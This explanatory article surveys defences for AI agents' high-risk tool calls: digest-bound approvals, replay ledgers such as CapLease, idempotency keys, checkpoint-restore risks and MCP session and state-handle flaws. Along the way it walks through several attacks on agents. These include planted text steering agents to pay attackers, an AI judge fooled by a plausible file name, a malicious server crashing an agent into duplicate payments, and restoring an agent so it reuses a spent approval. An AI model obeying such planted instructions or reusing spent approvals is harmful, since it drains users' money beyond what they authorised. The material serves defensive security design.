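In Xu and colleagues' comparison on 282 workflows, SUDP stopped every altered argument. Three systems that judge calls by policies, or by where the arguments came from, let through 17%, 3.2% and 2.5% of the alterations. Comparing a call with the exact one the user approved is more reliable than judging whether a changed call still looks acceptable. However, SUDP didn't stop semantic replay, because it issued a new grant whenever an agent repeated its request.

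Das places a similar check in the loop that runs an agent's tool calls. Just before each call, a function hashes the actual arguments and blocks the call if the hash differs from the approved one or if the approval has expired or already been used. A timeout also blocks the call. If the model proposes a search and a payment together, each needs its own approval.

For an agent that operates a screen, the digest must cover the form's values at the moment of submission, not just the model's description of what it is about to click. If the program can't read the form, it must refuse or pass the decision to someone else. Under this rule, one permission to "use the computer" can't cover every click in a session.

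The draft is an individual proposal by an independent inventor. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Das provides working code that passes all ten of its tests, including one in which the arguments change after the approval. The tests use made-up data and a fake tool, so they show that the mechanism works but not that a real deployment would be secure. Das acknowledges that the check is useless if the agent's software can reach the bank some other way, for example with a stored password. SUDP has an advantage here because the agent has no credential to use.

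### Approved actions that nobody wanted

A digest can show that the approved action ran, but not that the user wanted it. If planted text leads the agent to propose paying a thief and the user approves out of habit, the digest will still match. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation of SUDP, which carries out a dangerous operation if the user approves it.

One defence is to fix the action before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Sambrook and Sovio do this for agents that sign documents with a key held in secure hardware. Before the agent starts, the operator registers the hash of the document to be signed, using a command the agent can't call. If the agent later requests a signature on anything else, the system refuses. It holds only one registered hash at a time, because an attacker could otherwise swap one approved document for another.

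Sambrook and Sovio tested the system with an attack template from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to take control of an agent by planting text in what it reads. They paired each of three ordinary tasks with each of four attacker goals. Two goals were to get a different document signed, one was to get a document signed before the real task began, and one was to steal a private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times on each of three models, for 144 trials with the protections off and 144 with them on. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of trials without the protections and in none with them.

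The hash accounts for only part of that improvement. Attempts to steal the key failed against the protected system because it had no key file to steal, while the unprotected agent could read one from an ordinary folder. Excluding those attempts leaves 108 trials in each condition that test the hash. In these, 18 attacks succeeded without protection and none succeeded with it.

The 18.1% isn't a good estimate of how often agents in general would fall for such attacks. The researchers told every model to follow all instructions, and the total excludes a fourth model that fell for only one attack in 48. The zero is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model. A different document has a different hash, so the system refuses it even if the attacker has completely fooled the agent. With the protections in place, the agents still completed all 20 legitimate tasks they attempted.

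But the operator has to know the document in advance. For a payment, Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. This works if the user already knows that the supplier is owed $500, but not if the user wants the agent to open the mailbox and pay whatever is due, which is a large part of why people want an agent.

When nobody has registered a hash, the system requires a person's approval. In a second test, attackers planted instructions in tool descriptions, and the agent had an open-ended request to sign whatever needed signing. Without protection, the attack succeeded in 87% of trials on one model and 100% on another. With the approval rule, it never succeeded. However, no person took part, and the system refused each request when it timed out. In the legitimate tasks, the test software approved such requests automatically. The experiment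 therefore shows that the system requests approval, but it didn't test whether a busy person would notice the wrong document.

An AI judge was a poor substitute for that person. The judge blocked the attack in all 60 trials when the attacker replaced the requested "contract.txt" with "appendix_b.txt", but in none when the substitute was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". It had the file's name and size but not its contents, so it could only check whether the name seemed plausible.

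Sambrook and Sovio warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Their prototype doesn't limit the number of requests. It makes sense to save approval requests for payments to new accounts and other actions that are hard to undo.

### Misleading screens and compromised machines

A careful user can still approve the wrong action if the screen is misleading. If the agent writes the confirmation message, it could display "Pay Acme Supplies $500" while the phone signs the digest of a transfer to a different account. Every later check would pass because the signature matches the transfer.

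In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) produce the approval card and the signed digest from the same data. A gateway that the agent can't reach puts the call in standard form and draws the card from it. A passkey on the user's phone signs the digest of the same form, and the gateway then runs only the call it has stored. The agent therefore can't write the description or supply the arguments again.

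SUDP has similar requirements. The display must include every field of the operation, always show the same operation in the same way, and run on software the user trusts. This is easy for a payment with six fields. A complete display of a 300-line script meets the first requirement, but few users will read it. A summary brings back the original problem because somebody has to write it accurately.

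None of this helps if an attacker controls the device that displays and signs. Malware there can show the $500 transfer to the supplier and have the passkey sign something else. Yu and colleagues assume that the passkey is secure, and acknowledge that an attacker who fully compromises it can authorize any action. Sambrook and Sovio similarly exclude attacks on the core of the operating system. An attacker who takes over the custodian while it is making a payment can read the bank credential from its memory and use it without approval.

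It helps to keep the agent, the gateway and the approving device, such as a phone, on separate machines. Malware on the agent's computer can still propose a transfer to a thief's account, but it can't change what the phone shows or signs, so the user has a chance to notice that the account number is wrong.

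## Counting how often an approval has been used

Tying an approval to one exact transfer doesn't prevent semantic replay, in which the bank pays twice on one approval. If an acknowledgement is lost and the agent asks again, the gateway issues a second token with an unused nonce and the correct digest, and the bank sends another $500.

Xu and colleagues give each approval a budget, the number of uses the user agreed to. Semantic replay means issuing, admitting or carrying out the approval more times than the budget allows. A list of spent tokens catches an old token presented again, but it doesn't catch extra uses of the same approval under new tokens. A legitimate second payment can look the same as a replay. If the user owes the supplier another $500 next month and approves another transfer, the new request may match the old one in every field, but the bank should pay both because the user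 gave two approvals.

Even with a record of earlier actions, the gateway therefore can't distinguish a semantic replay from a second purchase by the contents of the request. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proves a version of this for workflows that pause until a person answers. If the same answer to the same pause arrives twice, the second copy may be an accidental duplicate, which should do nothing, or a request to run the action again. Unless the message marks the difference, the software has to treat both cases alike and will get one wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probability of handling a duplicate correctly and the probability of handling a new request correctly add up to at most one. The message needs a marker that shows which decision it belongs to.

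*Trident* (2026), a security architecture for agents, lets a user approve an exact call once and requires new approval if the agent proposes the same call again. This is a sensible default, but it relies on the user to notice the repeat. If the acknowledgement of a payment is lost, a second request to approve "$500 to Acme Supplies" looks like a sign that the first payment failed, and many people would probably approve it.

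### One record for each decision

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps its count in a ledger, a database that survives crashes. Each approval has one record, however many tokens the gateway issues for it. The record contains:

- the action's identity, σ (user, operation, arguments and target), in a standard form;
- the confirmation event, *e*, an identifier for the occasion on which the user approved;
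- the budget, *b*;
- the context, such as the program and the session;
- a start time, an expiry time and a permanent record number.

The ledger allows only one record for each pair of σ and *e*. When the agent asks again after the lost acknowledgement, the gateway finds the existing record and grants no new budget. Next month's transfer has the same σ but a new *e*, so it gets its own record.

The pair excludes the context, because otherwise an agent could get another $500 by opening a new session or passing the job to a colleague's agent. An agent that delegates the payment has to hand over part of its own budget, so the two agents can't both spend the same money.

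This works only if *e* stays the same when the user's phone sends the same tap twice. If the gateway gave each copy a new identifier, one decision would produce two records and two payments.

A record has one slot for each permitted use, so an approval for a single payment has one slot. The slot goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The approval is available, and the user can still revoke it.
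2. **Prepared.** Just before calling the bank, the gateway checks the request against the record and changes the slot from Issued to Prepared in one atomic operation. If several programs try this at the same moment, only one succeeds. The gateway also computes a key, *k*, by hashing the record number, the slot number and the name of the tool.
3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt containing *k*, and the gateway marks the slot as finished.

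A slot never returns to Issued. Revoking an approval also goes through the ledger, so if the user cancels just as the agent pays, whichever change reaches the ledger first takes effect.

Xu and colleagues prove that these rules give a chain of limits:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issued slots ≤ *b*

An admission is a slot that the gateway has let through to the tool, and an effect is something that actually happens outside, such as money leaving the account. Each step in the chain needs its own assumption:

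- *Issued slots ≤ b.* The ledger creates only one record per action and confirmation. This requires a standard form that gives equivalent calls the same identity, and a confirmation identifier that doesn't change on a retry.
- *Admissions ≤ issued slots.* Each slot can leave the Issued state only once. This requires a ledger that handles competing changes one at a time and never goes back to an earlier version of itself.
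- *Effects ≤ admissions.* Every retry for a slot carries the same *k*. This requires the bank to pay only once for each *k*.

The operator of the gateway can arrange for everything except the bank's behaviour.

### A crash between payment and acknowledgement

Suppose the gateway marks the slot as Prepared and sends the transfer with *k*. The bank pays $500 and stores *k* with the result. Then the gateway crashes before the receipt arrives.

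When it restarts, the gateway finds a slot in the Prepared state. This shows that it had permission to send the transfer, but not whether it did or whether the bank paid. Without needing to find out, the gateway sends the same transfer with the same *k*, and the bank finds the finished payment under *k* and returns the original receipt. If the gateway had crashed before sending anything, the bank would find no record of *k* and would make the payment. Either way, the supplier gets a single $500 payment, and the gateway marks the slot as Committed.

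If the bank ignores *k*, the gateway faces the same choice as when it decides whether to record a nonce before or after a payment. If it resends the transfer, the payment happens at least once but perhaps twice, and if it refuses, the payment happens at most once but perhaps never. The gateway needs the bank's help to ensure exactly one payment, because only the bank has a record of whether the money moved.

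*PACE* (2026), another system for controlling agents' tool calls, uses an at-most-once rule. It records each call before making it, and after a crash it retries only if the record is missing, because the call cannot have left the system without one. Its guarantee therefore limits how often a token is used, not how often the outside effect happens. The permits in *Agenra* also count as used when the tool fails. After a brief outage at the bank, the user may therefore have to approve a payment again, which is usually a smaller problem than a second payment.

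Whether software acts before saving its progress or saves first, the order alone doesn't prevent repeated or skipped actions after a failure. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the software acted first and in 93 when it saved first. These totals count both repeated and skipped actions. They don't indicate how often real crashes cause harm, because the failure always came at the worst moment.

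### Tests of CapLease

Xu and colleagues based their 10,152 trials of uncertain outcomes on 282 high-risk actions. The agents proposed 4,036 equivalent calls, and the rate was between 36% and 44% for every model family.

The researchers then used these repeated calls to compare controls. With ordinary single-use tokens, every attempt to reuse an old token failed, but the issuer supplied a new one every time the agent asked. The same happened with SUDP's grants. CapLease blocked every repeat and still let every legitimate first action through.

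In the comparison on 282 workflows, the three systems that judge calls by policies or by the origin of their arguments (Progent, PACT and AIRGuard) let through every newly issued token and every duplicate use of an old one. This isn't a flaw in their design, since they weren't built to count uses. But a better policy check wouldn't stop the duplicates, because a $500 payment that is acceptable at noon is still acceptable under the same policy a minute later.

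For each of the 282 actions, eight programs also tried to use one CapLease approval at the same time, and the ledger never admitted more uses than the budget allowed. The researchers ran 50 races per action between revoking an approval and using it, without a failure. They also tried budgets of one, two, five and ten uses. No approval exceeded its budget, and agents could use every legitimate budget in full, so CapLease did not stay within the limits simply by refusing every request.

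The hardest test killed and restarted the software in 12,000 different schedules, covering twelve possible crash points. No spent approval became usable again, and no action happened twice provided the receiving service honoured *k*. If the service ignored *k*, duplicates appeared when the crash came after the effect but before the receipt, as the chain of limits predicts.

These results are strong evidence for the ledger's logic but weaker evidence about a large deployment, because the tests used SQLite, a small database that normally keeps everything in one file. A bank with copies of its ledger in several data centres has to make those copies agree before it accepts a payment, which is harder.

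Existing agent software can fail at a much smaller scale. Khan had several processes resume the same paused workflow at once, and the approved action usually ran once for every process. With two processes on separate machines, the action ran twice in all ten attempts. The software behaved correctly when the processes took turns, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before doing any work, so the software lets one proceed and refuses the rest.

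### The same protection from an ordinary database

CapLease gives the acting program a signed manifest that lists the action, the budget, the expiry time and the rest of the record. To find out how much of the protection came from the manifest, Xu and colleagues built a second system, Server Ledger. It used the same records and state changes, but gave the program only a reference to the record, and the server did all the checking. Server Ledger matched CapLease in every replay test.

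The protection comes from the durable record, and the token's format hardly matters. A company with a reliable database could get the same protection by adding a uniqueness rule for actions and confirmations, and a column for the state of each slot. The signed manifest is convenient when separate components need to read the scope of an approval, but it doesn't make repeats less likely.

### Idempotency keys

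The key *k* is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries so that the receiving service can carry out the operation only once. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of setting a delivery address but not of sending $500.

A nonce, by contrast, has to change with every message. One payment can use both, with a new nonce for each attempt and the same key throughout.

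Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an IETF draft, set out how a web service should respond:

- If the key is new, the service processes the request.
- If the original request has finished, the service returns a response consistent with that result.
- If the original request is still running, the service returns a conflict error.
- If the key arrives with different contents, such as $5,000 instead of $500, the service returns an error.

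The draft warns that a client can't rely on the key unless the service is already known to support keys. A bank that doesn't support them may ignore the extra field and pay again.

Li proves that checking the account before retrying isn't enough to prevent a double payment if the original request may still be on its way. Suppose the agent's request times out. The request may be lost for good, or it may take effect after a delay δ. Until the payment shows up, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost payment within time T must therefore also send a second request when the first is only delayed. If new payments take a time λ to appear in the account history, the agent will pay twice whenever δ is greater than T + λ.

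Waiting longer works only if somebody knows the maximum delay. In Li's simulations, when delayed requests took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes exactly right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average episode took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys added to every service, software got 92% right in under a minute.

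Agents are quite good at using keys when a tool offers them. Across Li's tests, adding a key to every tool that lacked one cut the share of episodes with a duplicate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys inconsistently. In the delayed-request tests, agents retried 432 times with the original key and never caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of retries caused one. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. Having the gateway supply the key is safer than leaving it to the model.

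### Choosing a key and knowing when it expires

The gateway also needs a rule for making keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes each key by hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time bucket (a fixed block of time). The key is easy to compute without a ledger, but if the bucket changes between a payment and its retry, the retry gets a new key and the bank pays twice. A second agent that takes over the job also gets a new key, because the hash includes the agent's identifier. If the user deliberately approves two identical payments within one bucket, they share a key and the bank pays only once.

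*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the key from a hash of the approval's record, much as CapLease does. The key then stays the same for a given user decision, no matter when the action is retried or which agent retries it.

Services eventually delete keys. In the older version of its interface, the payment company Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, according to its documentation, *Idempotent requests*. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and Chargebee keeps them for only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. A service that has deleted a key treats the next request with that key as new. An agent that crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday could therefore pay the supplier twice, even if it uses the correct key both times.

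The last step in the CapLease chain, from admissions to effects, holds only while the bank stores the key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends retrying with the same key and contents for up to 24 hours, then stopping to find out what happened to the original request. A gateway should set a similar limit for slots left in the Prepared state and ask a person to check the account once that limit passes.

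### Agents restored from a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of an agent's state, doesn't undo the agent's actions in outside systems. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint was saved, the restored agent has no memory of it, but the money has still been spent.

In the attack on the LangGraph invoice workflow, a malicious receipt server made the agent fail just after it paid. *ACRFence* describes a version that works even when the bank checks for duplicates. The agent sends Bob $500 with a random reference number, and Bob's receipt service crashes it. The restored agent creates a new reference number, so the bank finds no match and Bob receives another $500. He can repeat this as long as the software keeps restoring the agent, and every payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

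The simulated bank in the *ACRFence* tests checked reference numbers, but this didn't prevent any of the duplicates. The paper attributes this to the unpredictability of language models, which can produce different text from the same starting point even on their most repeatable setting. That is only part of the explanation, because an ordinary program that picked a random reference after the checkpoint would have the same problem. The key has to exist before the checkpoint or be stored somewhere the restore doesn't affect. A restored agent using CapLease would get the original key because the restore doesn't roll back the ledger.

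Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back an approval it has already used. In the paper's example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. A malicious employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval, which puts the token back in its memory, and tells it to use the token to delete another customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the service checked only the token's signature, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. Two attempts would be too few to estimate a rate, but chance matters little here because the service's code determines the outcome. Tying the approval to a digest of the deletion request would also have stopped this attack, because the second request named a different customer.

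*ACRFence* proposes a defence that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring differences in minor details such as reference numbers but not in important ones such as the recipient. If the calls are equivalent, the agent gets the recorded response and the call isn't run again. If they differ, the system blocks the new call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. If the call reuses a spent credential, the system warns the agent first.

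This would save developers from writing rules for every tool. But the researchers haven't built it, and an attacker might fool the second model with misleading text in the arguments. Even without an attacker, a user who rewinds the agent to make a second, intended payment could get the old receipt back and believe the supplier had received both payments. A new confirmation event would make it clear that the user intended the second payment.

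*ACRFence* surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that enforced exactly-once tool calls. Khan tested particular releases and found that LangGraph avoided repeating finished work after a pause for approval but repeated it after a crash. CrewAI, another framework, repeated finished steps when restored from a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that LangGraph can also repeat an action that comes before the pause in the same step, because it restarts the step when the person answers. An agent could therefore pay twice, even without a crash, if a developer puts the payment just before the approval request in the same step.

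### What a ledger costs

CapLease's three steps take only 0.92 milliseconds on average, and the prototype handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers. However, the ledger has to store each record for as long as somebody could present the same confirmation again. *AGATE* (2026), a defence against attacks that combine several tool calls, keeps a ledger of limited size for each session. This uses less storage, but *AGATE* can't detect a repeat that falls outside those limits.

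A strict count will also block some repeats that the user wanted. *AGATE* requires another approval whenever it recognizes a repeated action, even if an existing approval would cover it. This is reasonable for a $500 transfer, but tiresome when an agent sends the same reminder to a team every morning. The user could approve several uses in advance, but an attacker who takes control of the agent could then use them all at once.

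Agents can safely complete more tasks when the gateway gives them a useful reason for refusing a call. Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in which an attack had interfered. Agents safely completed 9 tasks at first, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan. Almost half the tasks still failed, so a company that adopts strict counting should expect people to finish some of the work.

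Everyone also has to trust the ledger. Anyone who can edit it can mark a used approval as unused. An administrator can do the same accidentally by restoring an earlier backup after a disk failure. *ACRFence* cites a bug report for Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a saved copy of the database.

Suppose the backup lists the $500 approval as Issued, but the bank made the payment this morning. The restored ledger will allow the payment again, but it will compute the same key, so the bank can still catch the repeat if it hasn't deleted the key. If the user approved the transfer after the backup, the ledger has no record of it. Presenting the old confirmation again may create a new record with a new number and key, in which case the bank will pay again. After restoring a ledger, the operator should reject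 every confirmation from before the restore, compare the bank's records with what users approved, and ask them to approve anything still unpaid.

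## Session identifiers and state handles

A ledger that only counts uses can limit the $500 approval to one payment, but it doesn't control who makes that payment. A colleague's agent that finds the unused token could still present it first. To prevent this, the gateway has to check that the request comes from the session where the user gave the approval. That is hard when programs define sessions differently.

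### Connections, sessions, logins and tasks

A connection is a link over which two programs exchange data. It can break at any time, and the programs can open a new one without the user noticing. A login establishes which user or program is making a request, usually through a token the server can verify. A session groups several exchanges, usually under an identifier the server issues and the client sends back with each later request. A task is the job the user wants done, such as paying this month's invoices.

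Connections, logins, sessions and tasks start and end at different times. An agent may lose its connection three times while paying one invoice. One login can cover two chat windows, each with its own session. A task that waits overnight for a manager may outlast all of its sessions.

Developers cause problems when they use one of these in place of another. If a server accepts a session identifier as a login, anyone who has the identifier can act as the user. If it ties an approval to a connection, the approval is lost when the connection drops.

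### Hijacking and fixation

In session hijacking, an attacker obtains and uses someone else's session identifier. Older security guidance from the Model Context Protocol describes the simplest case, in which the server checks only the identifier and treats the attacker as the original user. In a second case, several servers share a message queue. The attacker sends one server a message with the victim's identifier, and another server takes it from the queue and delivers it to the victim's client. The agent then reads the attacker's text as if it were a genuine response.

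In session fixation, the attacker first obtains a session identifier, then gets the victim to use it, for example by sending a link that contains it. If the server keeps the same identifier when the victim logs in, the attacker has the identifier of a logged-in session.

Random identifiers prevent guessing, and expiry limits how long a stolen identifier works. Issuing a new identifier at login prevents the usual form of session fixation. The most useful defence is to check on every request that the session belongs to the caller, because a stolen or planted identifier is then useless to anyone else.

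JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a flaw that made session identifiers predictable in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a C++ web framework. The software used the memory address of each session's record as the session identifier. Because programs reuse memory addresses, an attacker could open and close many sessions, save their identifiers and wait for the server to give one of them to somebody else. This is close to fixation, since the attacker knows the identifier before the victim receives it.

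JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated the attack on a Claude client connected to a test server. The user asked for an image-processing package. The attacker flooded the server with requests under old identifiers, and the client showed the package the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine response. Many clients also check the number on each incoming message, but the numbers usually start low and increase in order, so an attacker can try low numbers until one works.

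The attacker needed network access to the server, which had to be using an older method of sending messages over the web. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 6.8 out of 10. According to GCVE's public database entry *CVE-2025-6515* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of publication.

Random identifiers would have prevented that attack, but they don't help once an identifier leaks. MCP's official Python SDK used random identifiers and could verify each caller's login. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), versions before 1.27.2 didn't check whether the caller was the person who had created the session. A colleague with a valid login and an identifier from a log could therefore send requests in the user's session and, on the newer of the two affected connection types, receive the results.

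The fixed version records who created each session and gives anyone else the same "not found" error it gives for a session that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use the error to test identifiers. If many people use the server through one shared application and their tokens name only the application, the kit treats them all as one principal (the user, agent or program in whose name a request is made). The operator therefore has to make sure the tokens also identify the user.

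The Ruby kit had a similar flaw. A second connection with the same identifier replaced the first, so an attacker received all the tool results instead of the victim. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) found that only two of the ten official kits, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users. MCP's guidance had recommended this check but not required it.

### Why MCP removed sessions

Up to version 2025-11-25, MCP clients had to begin with an opening exchange, but servers did not have to issue a session identifier (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). Version 2026-07-28 removed both the exchange and the identifier. Each request now carries all the protocol information a server needs to process it.

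*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the identifier's removal, argues that server developers could never tell what a session would cover. ChatGPT created a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop applications created one at launch and kept it until the user closed the program. Web clients typically created one each time a page loaded. Almost no client resumed an old session after losing its connection.

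Suppose a bank's server had tied the $500 approval to an MCP session. How long the approval lasted would then have depended on the client. In ChatGPT, the session would have ended before the agent could use the approval. In a desktop application, the approval might have stayed valid in every conversation until the user closed the program, perhaps days later. The Agentic AI Foundation warns of a related risk, that instructions from one conversation can influence another when both share state through one server.

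A session also gives an agent exactly one of each resource, such as a browser or a shopping basket. Alexander's example is an agent that sends out several subagents to research products. They should share a basket but need separate browsers, because they are visiting different sites. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but separate sessions give them separate baskets.

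The third reason is speed. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so a client had to fetch the tool list again for each session. If 20 subagents each connect to ten servers, they make 200 requests before any work starts. Without sessions, the main agent can fetch ten lists and share them with the subagents.

Removing sessions affected few servers. In an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, 90% didn't refer to the session identifier in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% used it as part of their login process. Companies' private servers may depend on sessions more. The designers removed sessions without a transition period, but servers that need them can stay on the old version. The older flaws therefore still matter wherever operators haven't installed the fixes.

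An approval may still need to be limited to one session, so the host or gateway now has to define its own sessions, as *aiAuthZ* and *HDP* do. It also needs a way to end them. MCP doesn't notify the bank when a user closes a chat, so the host has to revoke the approval, or the approval has to expire. Alexander argues that the old protocol was no better at ending sessions, because clients ended them after every call, after a network fault or not at all.

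### A shopping basket with and without an ownership check

A server that needs to keep data between calls can now issue a state handle, an identifier that the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Alexander uses an online shop as the example:

1. The agent calls `create_basket`, and the server returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`.
2. The agent calls `add_item` with the handle and a pair of shoes.
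3. The agent calls `checkout` with the handle.

MCP gives the handle no special status. Many services already return identifiers that later calls use, such as the number GitHub returns for each proposed code change.

Suppose the user pastes the conversation into a support ticket, and an attacker with an account at the same shop reads it. The attacker calls `add_item` with `bsk_a1b2c3` and an expensive watch. If the server verifies the attacker's login but looks up the basket by its handle without checking who owns it, it adds the watch to the user's basket. The user's agent then checks out and pays for it. Current Model Context Protocol guidance calls this attack state handle hijacking.

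The guidance recommends storing the basket under a key that combines the user's identifier with the handle, such as `user42:bsk_a1b2c3`. When the attacker, `user97`, calls `add_item` with that handle, the server looks for `user97:bsk_a1b2c3`, finds nothing and refuses. The server must take the user's identifier from the verified login token. If it accepted one from the tool's arguments, the attacker could enter `user42`.

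The same check prevents a kind of session fixation, in which an attacker creates a basket and plants its handle in a product review with an instruction to use it. Without the check, the agent might put the user's purchases and delivery address into a basket that the attacker can read. Because the server looks up the handle under `user42`, it doesn't find the attacker's basket.

But the check doesn't distinguish between baskets that belong to the same user. If planted text leads the agent to check out the wrong one, the check still passes because the handle belongs to the right user. An approval to check out should therefore name the handle, so that the action digest covers it.

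The recommended check also conflicts with one of the proposal's claimed benefits. Alexander suggests that a user could pass a basket to a colleague, but a server that stores the basket under `user42` will refuse the colleague. A shop that wants to allow sharing needs a list of permitted users for each basket. Subagents that use the user's own login don't have this problem.

### Handles on servers without a login

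Some servers have no login, so they can't check who owns a basket. Anyone with the basket's handle can use the basket, which makes the handle a bearer token. Alexander recommends that these handles contain at least 128 random bits, come from a cryptographically secure generator and expire after a limited time.

A value with 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take around 10²² years. The handle `bsk_a1b2c3` has only six characters after its prefix. If each can be a digit or a lower-case letter, there are 36⁶ possibilities, or about 2.2 billion. In a shop with 10,000 active baskets, an attacker would find one after roughly 220,000 guesses on average, which takes less than four minutes at 1,000 guesses a second. The handle is fine as an illustration but too short for a server without a login.

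An identifier's randomness matters as much as its length. The identifiers in oatpp-mcp were 64-bit numbers, but the attacker didn't need to search through them because the server kept reissuing old ones. The random UUID, one of Alexander's suggested formats, falls slightly short of the rule because six of its 128 bits are fixed, leaving 122 random bits, but this makes no practical difference.

A handle's length doesn't protect it if it leaks. Anyone who reads a 128-bit handle in a shared conversation can use it until it expires. That may be tolerable for a shopping basket that lasts 24 hours, but a bank shouldn't let anyone make transfers with a handle alone.

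### Critics of handles in the conversation

Pik (2026) objects in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that handles are easier to leak than the old identifiers. A session identifier was sent in a request header, which the model never saw and so couldn't repeat. A handle is part of the conversation, and people copy conversations into tickets, chat messages and shared transcripts. Kale (2026) adds in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that text planted in a ticket or a tool's output could give an attacker a working handle.

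Alexander accepts that handles will appear in more places, but replies that having a handle does not authorize someone to use it. A Google document's identifier appears in links and browser histories, but Google still checks whether each visitor has permission to open the document. A server that checks the caller on every request can treat its handles the same way.

This is a good reply for servers that have a login and make the check. Pik also overstates the old design's safety by describing its identifiers as bound to the user or the connection. Most of the official kits didn't bind them this way, and the flaw in the Python kit shows that a leaked header identifier could be just as dangerous. Pik gives much the same advice as Alexander, which is to check who owns a handle and to make it expire. Pik works for Backslash, a company that sells protection against these risks.

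The critics' objection that each developer has to write the check for handles is stronger, because some developers will probably forget. When the Python kit lacked a session check, its maintainers could fix the problem for every server that installed the update. They can't do the same for handles, because the kit can't tell which of a tool's arguments are handles. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit the new version with removing session hijacking at the protocol level, but warn that this leaves each developer to protect stored state. Descope, a company that sells login software, points out that a handle may just be a basket or workflow number, so a developer may not think to protect it.

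Putting handles in the conversation can help an agent find the basket again after a restart, because a client that saves its chats also saves the handles. The model can also pass a handle from one tool to another, which the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as often more powerful than hidden session state.

But the model can also copy a handle wrongly, or lose it when the host shortens a long conversation. Losing the handle of a basket is a nuisance, but an agent that loses the handle of a pending payment may start the payment again. Alexander suggests a tool that lists the user's existing handles, but MCP's extension for long-running tasks no longer has a standard way to list them. The designers removed it because they couldn't safely limit the list to the right caller without sessions. A bank that runs transfers as long-running tasks should provide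 its own list, restricted to the logged-in user.

### Data that a server hands out while waiting for an answer

Servers also send state to the client when they need to ask the user something during a call. Suppose the agent calls a bank's transfer tool, and the bank needs confirmation. The tool returns the question "Pay Acme Supplies $500?" with a block of data, `requestState`, that records how far the request has got. The host asks the user, and the client sends the original call again with the answer and the same `requestState`. The bank doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, and any of its servers can complete the transfer.

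The risk is that the client holds the server's state between requests. The release-candidate announcement illustrates the method with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a `requestState` encoded in base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse. Decoded, it reads `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. If a real server accepted this data without checking it, a malicious client could wait for the user to agree and then replace the three file names.

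Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to treat `requestState` as if an attacker had written it. If the data affects permissions, access to resources or the application's logic, the server must protect it against changes, for example with a message authentication code, and reject any copy that fails the check. The specification also recommends sealing three facts inside the protected data:

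- *The principal.* If one customer's `requestState` leaks, another customer can't use it.
- *A short expiry time.* The client can't save a confirmation and use it next month.
- *The originating request.* This can be the name of the method and a digest of its important arguments, so the client can't change the amount after the user confirms.

These checks don't make the data single-use. If the client resends a confirmed call after a lost acknowledgement, all three facts still match and the bank pays twice. If a server needs to accept a `requestState` only once, the specification requires the server to enforce that itself.

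The Python kit follows the recommendations closely. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, it encrypts the data and checks the method, the tool's name, a digest of the arguments, the principal and the service that issued it. The encryption uses a nonce, but the kit doesn't record which nonces it has accepted, so a confirmed transfer can pass these checks repeatedly until the data expires, which by default takes 600 seconds. If the server has no login, the kit also can't tie the data to a principal.

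The bank could fix this by putting a unique confirmation number inside `requestState` and using it as the idempotency key for the payment. All the bank's servers would then need to share a record of these numbers. The new design was partly meant to avoid shared storage, but shared storage is probably worth bringing back for payments.

By default, each Python server process also creates its own encryption key when it starts. After a restart, or if the retry reaches a different process, the server rejects the data and the user has to confirm again. This is safe but annoying. Operators who run several processes can avoid it by giving them all the same key.

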